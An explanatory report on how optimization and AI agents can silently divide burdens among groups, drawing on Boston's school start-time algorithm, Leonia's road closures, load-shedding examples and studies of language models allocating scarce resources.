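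The Henderson School teaches students with serious medical needs alongside other students, from kindergarten through high school. The district had promised exceptions for schools like it, but the plan moved its opening from 8:30 to 7:15. One father told WBUR that his family needed almost two hours to get out of the house with a three-year-old who used a feeding tube. Other Henderson parents welcomed the earlier finish. Still, the change conflicted with a commitment the district could have written into the model as a constraint.

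Within days, thousands of people had signed a petition against the plan. About 200 opponents attended a School Committee meeting, and five city councilors asked for a new plan. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* reports that Michelle Wu, then the council president, wanted no school's start time to move by more than an hour from one year to the next. Wu also asked the district to show how start times traded off against transportation costs. The cap would have been easy to add to the model, but it would have ruled out much of the plan because the median change was one hour.

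On December 22, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the changes had disrupted families' schedules more than the district intended. The district kept the new bus routes. Chang left six months later, according to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*, and the city council held a hearing on replacing the mayor-appointed School Committee with an elected one.

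### Why did the plan fail?

The Regulatory Review attributes much of the plan's failure to how the district presented the choice. Families could not experiment with the model, see the trade-offs of a different priority, or appeal a result. In 2018, months after the plan was dropped, the MIT team and the Boston Globe produced a simulation that let readers do some of this. According to the essay, though, too many families might have rejected such large changes however well the district explained them.

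Others saw better-off families defending an advantage. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito says he co-signed an op-ed blaming school officials but had second thoughts after meeting the MIT team. The team had a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, though white families made up about 15 percent of the district. The photograph is weak evidence of who opposed the plan, since some parents can get to a meeting more easily than others. But the old start times did favor wealthier neighborhoods, so families there had more to lose.

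That explanation doesn't fit the objections from civil rights groups. In a letter reported in *Read the letter from the NAACP* (2017), the Boston NAACP, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, and an East Boston community group supported later high school starts but condemned the changes for younger children. They argued that parents of color more often had low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, and would struggle to collect a child at 1:15 or 1:55 or to pay for care. One elementary school charged $325 a month for after-school care, before any extension of its hours, which is 15 percent of the income of a family of four living on $2,100 a month.

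Citizens for Public Schools cited the groups' estimate that the plan gave two thirds of Black and Latino elementary students schedules that families would find extremely hard to manage. The district's figure of 54 percent in the popular slot doesn't contradict this, because it covers students of all ages, and many elementary schools had to open earlier so that high schools could open later. The district had equalized access to a start time, while the civil rights groups cared about what each start time would cost a family. After the withdrawal, the NAACP and Lawyers' Committee asked in their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times* that future equity assessments include those economic differences.

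The high school students whom the later starts were meant to help disagreed about them. Many students and parents celebrated the change online, but when a youth program surveyed about three dozen students, all of them opposed it. Later starts could stop them from getting to jobs or picking up younger siblings, a burden that a measure of teenage sleep would miss, though the sample was tiny and came from one program. Citizens for Public Schools disputed the budget limit itself, arguing that a wealthy state could pay for better schools without saving money on buses.

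A clearer explanation of the trade-offs would probably have exposed some of these conflicts earlier, and the district could have fixed cases like Henderson before the vote. But many parents already knew their child's school would end at 1:55, and objected for that reason. Families who benefited from the old times and families who couldn't manage the new ones opposed the plan for different reasons, so no single change to the weights was likely to satisfy both.

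Two of the MIT researchers later tried another approach in San Francisco. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes a tool that let officials explore timetables themselves and led to new start times at all 133 schools in 2021. A majority of the elementary school families and staff who answered a survey approved, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). The circumstances were also easier. UVA Darden explains that a state law required later starts and that the schools were reopening after a year online, so families had less of a routine to lose.

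### Two roads into town

A school district committee can vote on a timetable, but nobody votes on the daily pattern of traffic, which results from thousands of drivers, or their navigation apps, each choosing a route.

A standard example named after the economist Arthur Pigou has two roads into a town. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers using it, so it takes half an hour when half of them use it and an hour when they all do. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it and spends an hour.

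The average travel time is *x*·*x* + (1 − *x*)·1, which is lowest at *x* = ½. Half the drivers then spend an hour on the wide road, the other half spend 30 minutes on the narrow one, and the average falls from an hour to 45 minutes. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains the gap through externalities, which are the effects, good or bad, of one person's decision on people who had no say in it. Each driver on the narrow road slows all the others there a little, but has no reason to consider that delay when choosing a route.

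The split of drivers with the lowest average travel time leaves nobody worse off than when everyone crowds onto the narrow road, so the improvement looks technical. But every driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching, and the improvement disappears if they all do. Someone has to decide who gets the faster road. If drivers alternated by day, each would average 45 minutes. A toll worth half an hour of a driver's time could produce the same split, but travel time and toll together would then be equivalent to an hour on either road. The whole gain would go to whoever received the toll money. If drivers differed in income, the toll would also tend to leave poorer drivers on the slower road.

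So far the example includes only drivers. Now suppose people live beside the narrow road, and sending every driver past their homes causes noise, fumes and danger equivalent to 0.4 hours per driver. The wide road runs through empty land.

| Share of drivers on the narrow road | Average travel time | Harm to residents, per driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (each driver picks the fastest route) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
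| 50% (lowest average travel time) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 30% (lowest total, counting residents) | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 0% (narrow road closed) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

If we replace the 0.4 with *r*, the total is lowest at *x* = (1 − *r*)/2. Here *r* is the weight given to residents' peace relative to drivers' time, and traffic counts can't determine it. An app that finds each driver the fastest route leaves *r* out, and so does a city that minimizes total travel time. If people live beside the wide road too, *r* becomes the difference in harm between the two roads. It could be negative, and then keeping traffic off the narrow road would do more harm than good.

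Closing the narrow road leaves drivers no slower than when they all used it, but only because the wide road in this example never gets congested. On real roads, drivers sent away from one town's streets slow traffic somewhere else.

*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists some of the harms that *r* would have to cover. Navigation apps can send heavy traffic past schools, block access to hospitals and wear out roads not built for it, which local authorities and residents must then pay to repair. The interests of parents and truck drivers, among others, may conflict with those of app users.

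### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is about a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York, and drivers had used it as a shortcut for decades. In WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), the police chief blamed apps such as Waze for regularly sending thousands of cars a day through the town, which had only 18 officers. In January 2018 Leonia closed about 60 streets at rush hour to drivers who didn't live or have business there, with a $200 penalty for violations.

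The closures helped some people and burdened others. *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018) summarizes a CityLab report that traffic became calmer but small businesses complained of losing customers. In a neighboring town, residents quoted in The Press Group's *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke* objected to police stops and to state money paying for "essentially private roads." Jacqueline Rosa, who drove through Leonia every day to get home to Edgewater, told News 12 New Jersey that without the side streets drivers had to join the New York traffic. She sued, and the state's transportation department joined the case.

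A judge struck down the ordinances in August 2018 because the closures affected a state road and Leonia had never sought the department's approval, as required (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). CBS News reported that the judge also ordered the borough to tell navigation companies that the streets were open. Leonia's attorney said that the borough had never enforced the rule. If so, drivers may have stayed away mainly because of the warning signs and the apps' maps.

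Leonia passed revised ordinances, and the state transportation commissioner rejected them as illegal without examining the borough's evidence. In Superior Court of New Jersey's *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020), an appeals court ordered a proper review. The test under state law is whether such a rule would promote safety and keep traffic moving on public roads. That test could cover the danger to children crossing the street, but it doesn't obviously cover the noise outside their bedrooms.

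After reviewing the evidence, the commissioner rejected the ordinances again, and the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld the decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). The state's traffic counts showed complicated rush-hour traffic but did not support the common explanation that navigation apps were to blame. The commissioner concluded that drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge by local streets were not the cause. Leonia had relied heavily on a 1998 traffic report. The commissioner also found that the restrictions would create more traffic problems and hazards.

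The counts are better evidence than the police chief's impression, although the court reviewed the commissioner's decision deferentially and did not assess the traffic itself. The finding also concerns only traffic bound for the bridge, and a commuter like Rosa, who crossed Leonia to get home, would still bother people living on the route. The counts also don't show how much traffic the apps added, since that would require comparing routes with and without the apps' advice.

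### Does rerouting make residents' air worse?

An objective can accidentally benefit people it leaves out. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulates traffic, emissions and the resulting pollution at people's homes in the village of Schattdorf. Without rerouting, nitrogen dioxide was highest in a cluster of streets in the southwest. When the simulation offered faster routes to 5 percent of vehicles every six minutes, most of that cluster disappeared, though levels on a few streets stayed elevated. Rerouting 10 or 15 percent brought no further improvement, because the vehicles with a faster alternative had already switched. Carbon monoxide barely changed. These results come from one run in one village with several parallel streets, and a village with a single main road would leave little room for rerouting.

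A route chosen to limit pollution exposure may still ignore the exposure of the people who live along it. *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026) looks for routes through New York City that reduce the traveler's own exposure. Fine-particle pollution from traffic can differ by a factor of two or more between adjacent parallel streets in Manhattan. The shortest routes rely more on highways, while the healthier ones tend to use local streets with cleaner air. One driver on such a street barely affects anyone else's air, but an app that recommended the route to thousands would send their exhaust past the homes there.

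## How could an agent detect that a task divides burdens among groups?

People who ask an AI agent to "use fewer buses" or "minimize losses" usually don't mention who will bear the burden. To find out whether a task divides burdens among groups, the agent has to examine the optimization model it is about to solve.

### Where values enter a model

Laufer and colleagues find value judgments at every stage of an optimization, from modeling and measurement to computing and application. An agent could use their list of these judgments to search a model. The table adapts the list and adds group boundaries, time horizons and ties, which mattered in the blackout, transplant and timetable cases.

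| Place in the model | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | Effects that no part of the formula counts | A shirt maker minimizes textile costs and switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions |
| Goal or constraint | Whether a value sets the aim or only a minimum | A transport company maximizes profit and gives poor areas the least service its contract allows |
| Fixed inputs | Numbers that one team takes as given because another team chose them | A highway agency settles its carpool lanes first and its tolls afterward, though each affects the other |
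| Measurement | A stand-in for what matters | Predicted health costs stand in for health needs |
| Group boundaries | People whose losses disappear into an average | Boston's figures for all students hid the early dismissals at elementary schools |
| Time horizon | Gains and losses after the cutoff | The UK liver score stops counting after five years |
| Ties | Which of several equally good plans the software returns | The order of lines in a file decides who loses power |
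| Solver shortcuts | How far from the best plan the software may stop | A 5 percent tolerance moves an outage from one zone to another |

Treating a value as a constraint instead of a goal can greatly change the result. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private companies might maximize profit while meeting a minimum level of access for poor neighborhoods, or a public agency might maximize access within a budget. Both arrangements include the same two values, but the companies have no reason to provide more than the minimum access.

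A constraint can be trivial, meaning that the best plan would be the same without it. If an operator must cut a total of 30 MW across two zones, North and South, a rule that neither may lose more than 35 MW sounds protective but has no effect, because neither zone would lose more than 30 MW anyway. An agent can find such rules by removing each one in turn and solving the problem again.

The choice of what to measure can do more damage because the formula may look right. Laufer and colleagues cite research on an algorithm that helped distribute health services to 200 million Americans a year. Its designers trained it to predict future health costs. Black patients historically had less access to care, which lowered spending on them, so the algorithm recommended too few of them for extra help.

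Solver settings can also shift burdens. Software often stops once it has proved that its plan is within a set percentage of the best one. In the North and South example, the cheapest plan costs $720,000, and moving one megawatt of the cut from South to North adds $12,000. A 5 percent tolerance, or $36,000, would let the software return a plan that moves up to 3 MW. Moving 3 MW would cut off 750 households in the North and spare 1,500 in the South.

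Ties between plans can matter even more. If an outage cost the same in both zones, every division of the 30 MW would have the same total cost. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, ends at a corner of the set of possible plans, so it would cut all 30 MW from one zone. An interior-point method, also standard, would split the cut equally unless a later step moved the solution to a corner. An engineer who chose an algorithm for its speed would also be choosing how to divide the outage between the zones.

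Nearly every model contains several of these choices, and most are harmless. Calling the result "optimal" doesn't show which ones are harmless, because any decision is optimal for some objective and some set of options, as Laufer and colleagues point out.

### Four checks

An agent could narrow the search with four checks.

| Check | Question | Origin of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Shared limit | Would more of the scarce resource help anyone? | Shadow prices, a standard tool of optimization |
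| Incidence | Who gains and who loses under each workable plan? | Distribution tables, which economists use for taxes |
| Weights | Does the best plan change when a contested weight changes? | Sensitivity analysis, a standard tool of engineering |
| Mandate | Has a body with authority already set that weight for this use? | Ordinary legal and administrative work |

The individual methods are well established, but combining them to detect political decisions is a proposal, and apparently no one has published a trial of the combination on AI agents. Researchers have tried something close to the incidence check on language models, and a philosopher has independently proposed something close to the weight check without testing it.

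### Does a shared limit bind?

A limit binds when loosening it would allow a better plan. Its shadow price is the improvement in the objective from one more unit of whatever is scarce. Optimization software reports shadow prices automatically for many kinds of problems.

Suppose an agent plans the supply for North and South every few minutes, using the rule that minimizes dollar losses. Demand stays at 80 MW all evening while power plants fail.

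| Time | Supply | Cuts | Shadow price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 p.m. | 90 MW | None | $0 |
| 6 p.m. | 70 MW | 10 MW in the South | $6,000 |
| 7 p.m. | 50 MW | 30 MW in the South | $6,000 |
| 8 p.m. | 35 MW | 40 MW in the South, 5 MW in the North | $9,000 |

At 5 p.m. the operator can give the North another megawatt without taking any from the South, but at 6 p.m. it can't. The agent's instructions, objective and software haven't changed, but its routine task now divides a shortage between two groups. An agent that checked for conflict only at the start of its shift would miss the change, so it should check the shadow price each time it solves the problem.

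The agent can also use the price to judge how hard to look for an alternative to cutting power. If a factory would accept $4,000 per megawatt-hour to shut down for the evening, paying it would be cheaper than cutting power to the South.

A limit's shadow price can be positive when people's interests don't conflict, and zero when they do. A farmer with too little water for two fields faces a binding limit, but bears the whole loss whichever field goes dry. An app that gives each driver the fastest route may have no binding limit in its formula, yet residents still get the noise because the formula doesn't include them. The agent therefore needs at least a rough incidence table even when the price is zero.

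Some scarce resources, such as livers and buses, come only in whole units, so the usual shadow price may not exist for them. The agent can instead solve the problem again with one more bus and compare the results.

### Who bears what under each plan?

An incidence table lists the groups a decision affects and what each plan does to them. Suppose the utility has a separate file of 240 households that use medical equipment, 40 in the North and 200 in the South. A village outside both zones also gets its water from a private pump in the South. If outages fall at random within each zone, the table looks like this:

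| Group | In the utility's records? | Least dollar loss | Fewest household-hours | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 North households | Yes | 0 lose power | 7,500 | 3,750 |
| 20,000 South households | Yes | 15,000 | 0 | 7,500 |
| 240 households with medical equipment | In a separate file | 150 | 30 | 90 |
| 3,000 villagers who rely on the pump | No | 75% chance of losing water | No loss | 37.5% chance |

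The villagers are the easiest group to miss because they aren't customers. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) finds that most publicly reported generative AI incidents harmed people or organizations that were not using the system. Press reports probably overrepresent some harms, such as deepfakes, so the finding may not apply to optimization. But it is a good reason for an agent to consider people who aren't on the list of users.

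No agent can list everyone a task affects, though. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that helps doctors take notes, which also affects patients, caregivers, insurers and hospital administrators. It says that naming all the indirect stakeholders can seem intractable, and advises designers to identify the most consequential ones early. On a grid, an agent could start by following each physical connection one step beyond the grid model, from the power line to the pump and from the pump to the village.

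*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a prompt that is the closest thing to this step that researchers have tried on language models. Before recommending anything, the model has to describe the decision-maker, then name at least six affected parties, starting with those closest to the decision. It also has to state what each party could gain or lose and at least one specific thing that remains unknown. The prompt would probably help an agent find the villagers, but it is meant for people who bring an ethical dilemma to an adviser, and it produces sentences rather than quantities that an agent could compare across plans.

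*Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes a related system in which four language-model agents, one of them an ethics advocate, discuss a description of planned software and then draft ethics requirements for it. The paper compares their draft with a human expert's. Such a draft might include "treat neighborhoods fairly," but an agent choosing among plans would still have to work out how each plan affects each neighborhood.

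*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) describes a method for calculating how well each possible policy serves the decision-maker and, separately, the people affected, including how unequally the benefits fall across groups. The method then maps the achievable combinations so that people can see the trade-offs before choosing a policy. The user still has to choose the groups and a definition of fairness, such as one based only on the worst-off group.

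The agent should draw up the table more than once, with different groups each time, because one set of groups can hide differences that another shows. In Boston, for example, a table by race needed a second one that separated elementary from high schools.

### Does the best plan change with the weight?

The agent next solves the problem several times, changing only the contested weight. In the North and South example that weight is λ, the price in dollars of one household-hour without power. If the operator cuts *n* megawatts in the North and the rest in the South for four hours, the total loss in dollars is

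720,000 + 60,000λ + *n*(12,000 − 1,000λ)

Moving a megawatt of the cut from South to North adds $12,000 in losses but saves 1,000 household-hours, so the best plan changes at λ = $12. The table shows the total loss in thousands of dollars.

| λ | Cut only the South | Equal split | Cut only the North | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 720 | 900 | 1,080 | South |
| $8 | 1,200 | 1,260 | 1,320 | South |
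| $12 | 1,440 | 1,440 | 1,440 | All tie |
| $20 | 1,920 | 1,800 | 1,680 | North |

The table also shows why the equal split is never the only best plan. Its dollar loss and household-hours are each exactly halfway between those of the two extreme plans, so for any λ its total is the average of their totals and can't be lower than both. An agent that tried a thousand values of λ and reported every winner would probably give the operator two options and omit the equal split, which many residents would consider fairest.

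The agent has to change the form of the objective as well as the weight to find the equal split. A rule that protects the worst-off zone minimizes the larger of the two losses instead of their sum. If the loss is the share of a zone's demand that goes unmet, the best plan cuts 15 MW in each zone. If it is the number of households without power, the North loses 20 MW and the South 10 MW, which disconnects 5,000 households in each. If it is measured in dollars, the North loses 12 MW and the South 18 MW, which costs each zone $432,000.

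Protecting the worst-off household would require a different kind of plan. Each of the plans so far leaves some households without power for all four hours. If the equipment allowed the operator to rotate the outages, every household could lose power for an hour and a half instead.

Almost any answer flips at some weight, so a flip matters only if it falls within the range that people reasonably defend. If consumer groups and businesses had argued for values of λ between $8 and $20, the flip at $12 would mean that their disagreement decides who loses power. If everyone's estimates fell between $1 and $5, they could all accept cutting power to the South while still disagreeing about λ. An agent that tests too narrow a range could wrongly conclude that the disagreement doesn't matter, so it should take the range from surveys, past decisions and recorded objections, and state the source of each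 end.

Engineers already run tests like this for other reasons. Wang (2026) notes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that designers of self-driving cars study how a car's planned path changes with the weights on safety, comfort and progress. They do this to find settings that work reliably in many driving conditions, and do not claim that the weights distribute risk fairly.

Wang also describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across US regions. They recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances under each rule. They kept only the rules on the Pareto frontier, where improving one measure means worsening another, and left policymakers to choose among them. Once someone sets a rule's weights, the rule ranks patients automatically, so an agent that looked only at individual liver offers would never see a trade-off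 to refer to anyone.

### Has anyone already set the weight?

If the answer flips, the agent should look for a statute, a regulator's order or a published policy that already fixes the weight. It has to be in force, come from a body with authority over the matter, and cover the use and the people in question. In Texas, the interim value of an outage came from the right commission, but it applied to planning, not to choosing which neighborhoods lose power in an emergency. PJM's plan to cut power to data centers first had exact definitions and its board's support, but lacked the federal approval it needed.

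Suppose the regulator of the two-zone grid adopted λ = $20 for emergency cuts after a public hearing. The best plan would still change at λ = $12, and people in the North might still object, but the operator would no longer have to choose λ. If the regulator had adopted $20 only for deciding where to build power lines, the weight for emergency cuts would still be undecided.

An agent will often look for such decisions in its own instructions. Programmers commonly give coding agents a project file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes how to work. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examines 702 samples from 679 configuration files and identifies 30 categories of ethical consideration. An operator could use the same kind of file to record a mandate, the body that made the decision, and the uses it covers. But an instruction in the file shows only what its writer wanted, and the writer may have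 had no authority over the people affected. It is also unclear how much ethical instructions change what agents do, and the paper suggests building benchmarks to find out.

In many projects there will be nothing to find because nobody noticed a choice. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds a feature to a program and also decides how long to keep users' data, whether to log personal details, and whether a new screen works with blind users' screen readers. A developer then approves all of it together. The paper reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents but still lists when an agent should ask about such decisions as an open research question.

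### Can a machine recognize a hard choice?

The weight check looks for choices that calculation alone can't settle. Philosophers have studied a similar problem within a single person's values. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* defines a hard choice as one between options that a person can compare, but that are neither better or worse than each other nor equally good. Such options are "on a par," and typically each is better in some respects, as with a career in medicine and one in architecture.

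Philosophers distinguish hard choices from ties by imagining a small improvement to one option. If two jobs were exactly equal, adding $100 a year to one salary would make that job better. Someone who still has no preference after the raise didn't regard the jobs as equal before it.

Chang proposes that machines should recognize hard choices and bring in a person to make them. On this view, flipping a coin is acceptable when nobody can compare the options, but not when they are on a par. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarizes a 2025 talk in which Chang criticized adjusting an AI system's weights until its results look acceptable. People resolve a hard choice by committing to one option, which makes that option better for them. Chang argued that a machine could predict such a commitment but not make it for them.

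*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's project to build systems that work this way. In recruitment, for example, the system would flag two candidates who are on a par, and the hiring committee would clarify which values mattered most. Its answer would shape how the system handled later candidates. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models.

Wang argues that agents designed as optimizers can't recognize hard choices. An agent that combines its objectives into a single score must score one option higher or score both the same, so it can't represent a pair in which neither option is better and the two aren't equal. Listing the Pareto frontier doesn't identify hard choices, because the frontier also includes pairs that nobody finds hard. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both on the frontier, since choosing either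 means giving up something of value. Measuring the agent's uncertainty doesn't identify hard choices either, because the agent may be just as uncertain when the options are equal or when it lacks information.

Wang suggests giving the agent several scoring models, each with slightly different but defensible weights. If all the models give the same option the highest score, the agent prefers that option; otherwise, it flags a hard choice.

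The North and South example illustrates the idea. With λ = $12, a single optimizer scores the two extreme plans equally, so saving one dollar on either would decide between them. With two models, one using λ = $10 and the other λ = $14, the first ranks cutting the South ahead by $60,000 and the second ranks cutting the North ahead by the same margin. Saving a dollar changes neither ranking, and the rankings differ until one plan becomes more than $60,000 cheaper. Wang's idea is close to the weight check, but Wang developed it for a different purpose and did not test whether it is technically feasible.

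Wang's objection is weaker for agents built on language models. Wang accepts that such models can call a choice hard and explain why, but argues that they are predicting text rather than weighing real objectives. Even if that is right, a language-model agent can run an optimizer several times with different weights and compare the answers, though it would still need someone to say which weights are defensible.

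A hard choice in this sense need not be political. Wang finds it hard to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a vacation, but the decision binds nobody else. In the shortage, a resident of the South and a shopkeeper in the North might each find the choice easy and still disagree. The weight check would detect their disagreement, but not whether anyone finds the choice hard. More computing power won't supply the answer in either kind of case. Villiger (2026) similarly concludes in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that if the values of an individual's options don't determine the rational choice without AI, help from AI doesn't change that.

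### Would a language model think to check?

An agent can have all these tools and still not realize a task calls for them. The evidence on what language models notice is indirect. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models to identify what mattered morally in a series of short scenarios. Members of the public then judged the models' answers against those of laypeople. On scenarios from earlier research, no model did worse than the laypeople, and four did better. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these, three models did worse than the laypeople.

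The difference was modest, since the fitted results imply that judges would prefer the weakest model's answer to the lay answer about 41 percent of the time. The researchers also chose the best lay response to each scenario, which made the comparison harder for the models.

Models from early 2026 seem harder to distract. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them 1,000 cases, with and without irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but had little effect on their content. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a model's lists with and without distractions was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The researchers caution that a stable answer isn't necessarily good,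 and that analyzing cases in text doesn't establish competence in practice.

In both studies, the models were told to look for moral features. An operator asking for a load-shedding plan would not give that instruction. The 2025 study also excluded questions about institutions and political legitimacy. So neither study shows whether a model would notice, without being told to look, that an engineering task contained a political decision.

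A model that raises fairness may apply its own definition of it. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), an audit of how language models judge allocations, warns that a model whose idea of fairness changes with the wording of the prompt can silently shape outcomes. It recommends showing users the criterion. In the weight check, an agent could do this by varying its own preferred fairness rule along with the other settings.

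### How the checks can fail

Missing data can reverse an answer without triggering any of the checks. Suppose the utility counts each apartment building with a shared meter as one customer, so its records show 20,000 households in the South when there are 24,000. They use the same 40 MW, so each megawatt-hour cut there causes 600 household-hours of outage, not 500. The value of λ above which the answer switches from cutting the South to cutting the North then drops from $12 to about $8.57. If the regulator has set λ at $10, the agent would choose the South based on the utility's records when the correct figures would lead it to choose the North. Varying λ won't reveal the missing households. The agent might find them by comparing the customer list with a census, and where it can't find a number, it should write "unknown" in the table rather than zero.

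Proxies can hide disparities even when the data are complete. An agent that compared Black and white patients with the same costs might find that the health-cost algorithm treated them alike, but comparing equally ill patients would reveal the disparity. Deleting race from the data wouldn't fix this, because costs would still reflect unequal access to care. So the agent should try different measures of the outcome as well as different weights, at least when people dispute what the measure stands for.

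A large task can divide burdens even when none of its parts seems to. Suppose one agent estimates outage costs from a survey, another lists the circuits that serve hospitals, and a third finds the cheapest set of cuts. The third agent receives the costs and exemptions as fixed inputs, so it may have no contested weight to vary. Checking each part separately could therefore miss the division of burdens, the kind of mistake Laufer and colleagues call a faulty modularity assumption. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) studied language-model agents that negotiated over how to divide resources, and concluded that it was better to judge fairness across the whole system than agent by agent. Those agents weren't passing work along a chain, but the lesson probably applies here too. Someone has to make the incidence table for the combined result and trace any large loss back through the steps that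 produced it.

Small burdens can also add up over time. A 20-minute outage may seem too small to report, but a rule that picks the same street on 30 evenings leaves it without power for a total of ten hours.

The checks can also flag tasks that are hardly political. Suppose an assistant has to schedule a weekly call between offices in London and San Francisco. Few hours suit both, so a shared limit binds. A 5 p.m. call in London is at 9 a.m. in San Francisco, and moving it earlier would spare the London staff's evening but cut into the San Francisco staff's sleep. The best time depends on how much weight each office gets, and no company policy sets those weights. All four checks point to an unsettled conflict, but the staff would be annoyed if the assistant treated the task as one.

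False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 tasks contain a political decision, and the checks catch nine of them but wrongly flag 5 percent of the other tasks. About 50 of the roughly 59 alarms would be false.

Filtering the alarms by the agent's confidence wouldn't solve this. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) evaluates whether language models refer a decision to a person when their estimated chance of being correct falls below a threshold, which depends on the costs of a mistake and of a person's time. If a mistake costs 20 times as much as a review, the agent minimizes its expected cost by asking whenever it is less than 95 percent sure. But an agent could be 99 percent sure that cutting only the South minimizes dollar losses and go ahead without considering whether dollar losses were the right thing to minimize.

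Filtering by stakes would work better. The agent could estimate how much the worst-off group stands to lose, whether anyone can reverse the decision, and whether the people affected can refuse it. The two offices can move their call next week or take turns with the inconvenient hour. The 15,000 households in the South can't opt out of the outage, and the harm may be permanent for those that depend on medical equipment.

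## What do current AI models do when asked to divide scarce resources?

Researchers have mostly studied the easier case, in which the prompt openly tells a language model to divide something scarce. Models nearly always do so, but the rule they use changes with the setup. In one experiment they concentrated work on a few team members, and in another they allocated a kidney by lottery.

### A mayor and twelve workers

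Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*) told 20 language models to act as the mayor of a small town and assign each job in a large project to one of 12 team members. The members were smaller language models of varying ability, and the jobs were mathematics problems and research questions. Members earned a commission for each job they received, even if they got the answer wrong, so the jobs were the scarce resource. The experiment had 63 cases of 50 jobs each. Within a case, the same members tended to do best throughout, so the mayor could raise output by giving them more jobs or increase equality by spreading the jobs more evenly.

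After every assignment the model saw the team's return, which is the number of correct answers divided by their computing cost. It also saw the Gini coefficient for the jobs, which is 0 when everyone has had the same number and approaches 1 when one member has had them all. The final score combines the two:

score = (1 − Gini) × return

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
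| Rule: whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: whoever has had the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (fifth) | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 (sixteenth) | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5 High (last) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Every model got a higher return than random assignment but distributed the work less equally. Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random assignment. Both simple rules in the table beat all 20, though a third rule, which used the six members with the best returns, did worse than any model. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models strongly prioritize output, even when the result is severe inequality.

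Some of the low scores reflect poor allocation more than a preference for output. GPT-5 had both a lower return and a less equal distribution than DeepSeek-V3. Grok 4 did worse on both measures than a rule that gives each job to whoever has had the fewest. Shi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to reliance on the benchmark results that described each member at the start. The number of jobs GPT-5 gave each member had a correlation of 0.80 with those initial ratings, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3, whose allocations depended more on how members actually performed.

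The formula also sets how much equality counts relative to return. Because it multiplies the two measures, a 10 percent gain in either one raises the score by the same proportion. Shi and colleagues chose this form so that no allocator could score well by abandoning one aim, which is reasonable, but other formulas would achieve that too. If the score used the square root of equality, for example, equality would count for less. A recalculation from the average figures then puts only two of the 20 models below random assignment, and the best-returns rule scores higher than the fewest-jobs rule. (With the original formula, the same averages put 12 models below random assignment, so they only approximate the published scores.) The claim that most models allocate worse than random assignment therefore depends on a trade-off that people could reasonably dispute.

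The model also couldn't refer that trade-off to anyone. Its instructions were to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", without specifying how much of one to give up for the other. It had to name a team member every time, whether or not it recognized the conflict.

Changing the instructions changed the results. When Shi and colleagues threatened ten of the models with penalties for inequality, the equality measure rose by 0.08 on average and the return fell by about 6. Presenting fairness as a value in itself raised equality by only 0.02. An operator could shift burdens between groups by adding a sentence like this to the instructions, and a reviewer who checked only the numerical weights would miss it.

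When the researchers limited models to one sentence of explanation, most of the models tested divided resources less equally. The researchers interpret this as a stronger preference for output. However, the return for Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS also fell, from 69 to 47, which looks more like careless allocation.

### Who gets the kidney?

Jobs for software only loosely resemble the resources people need. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on choices that researchers had already put to human participants. Each question describes two patients and one available kidney.

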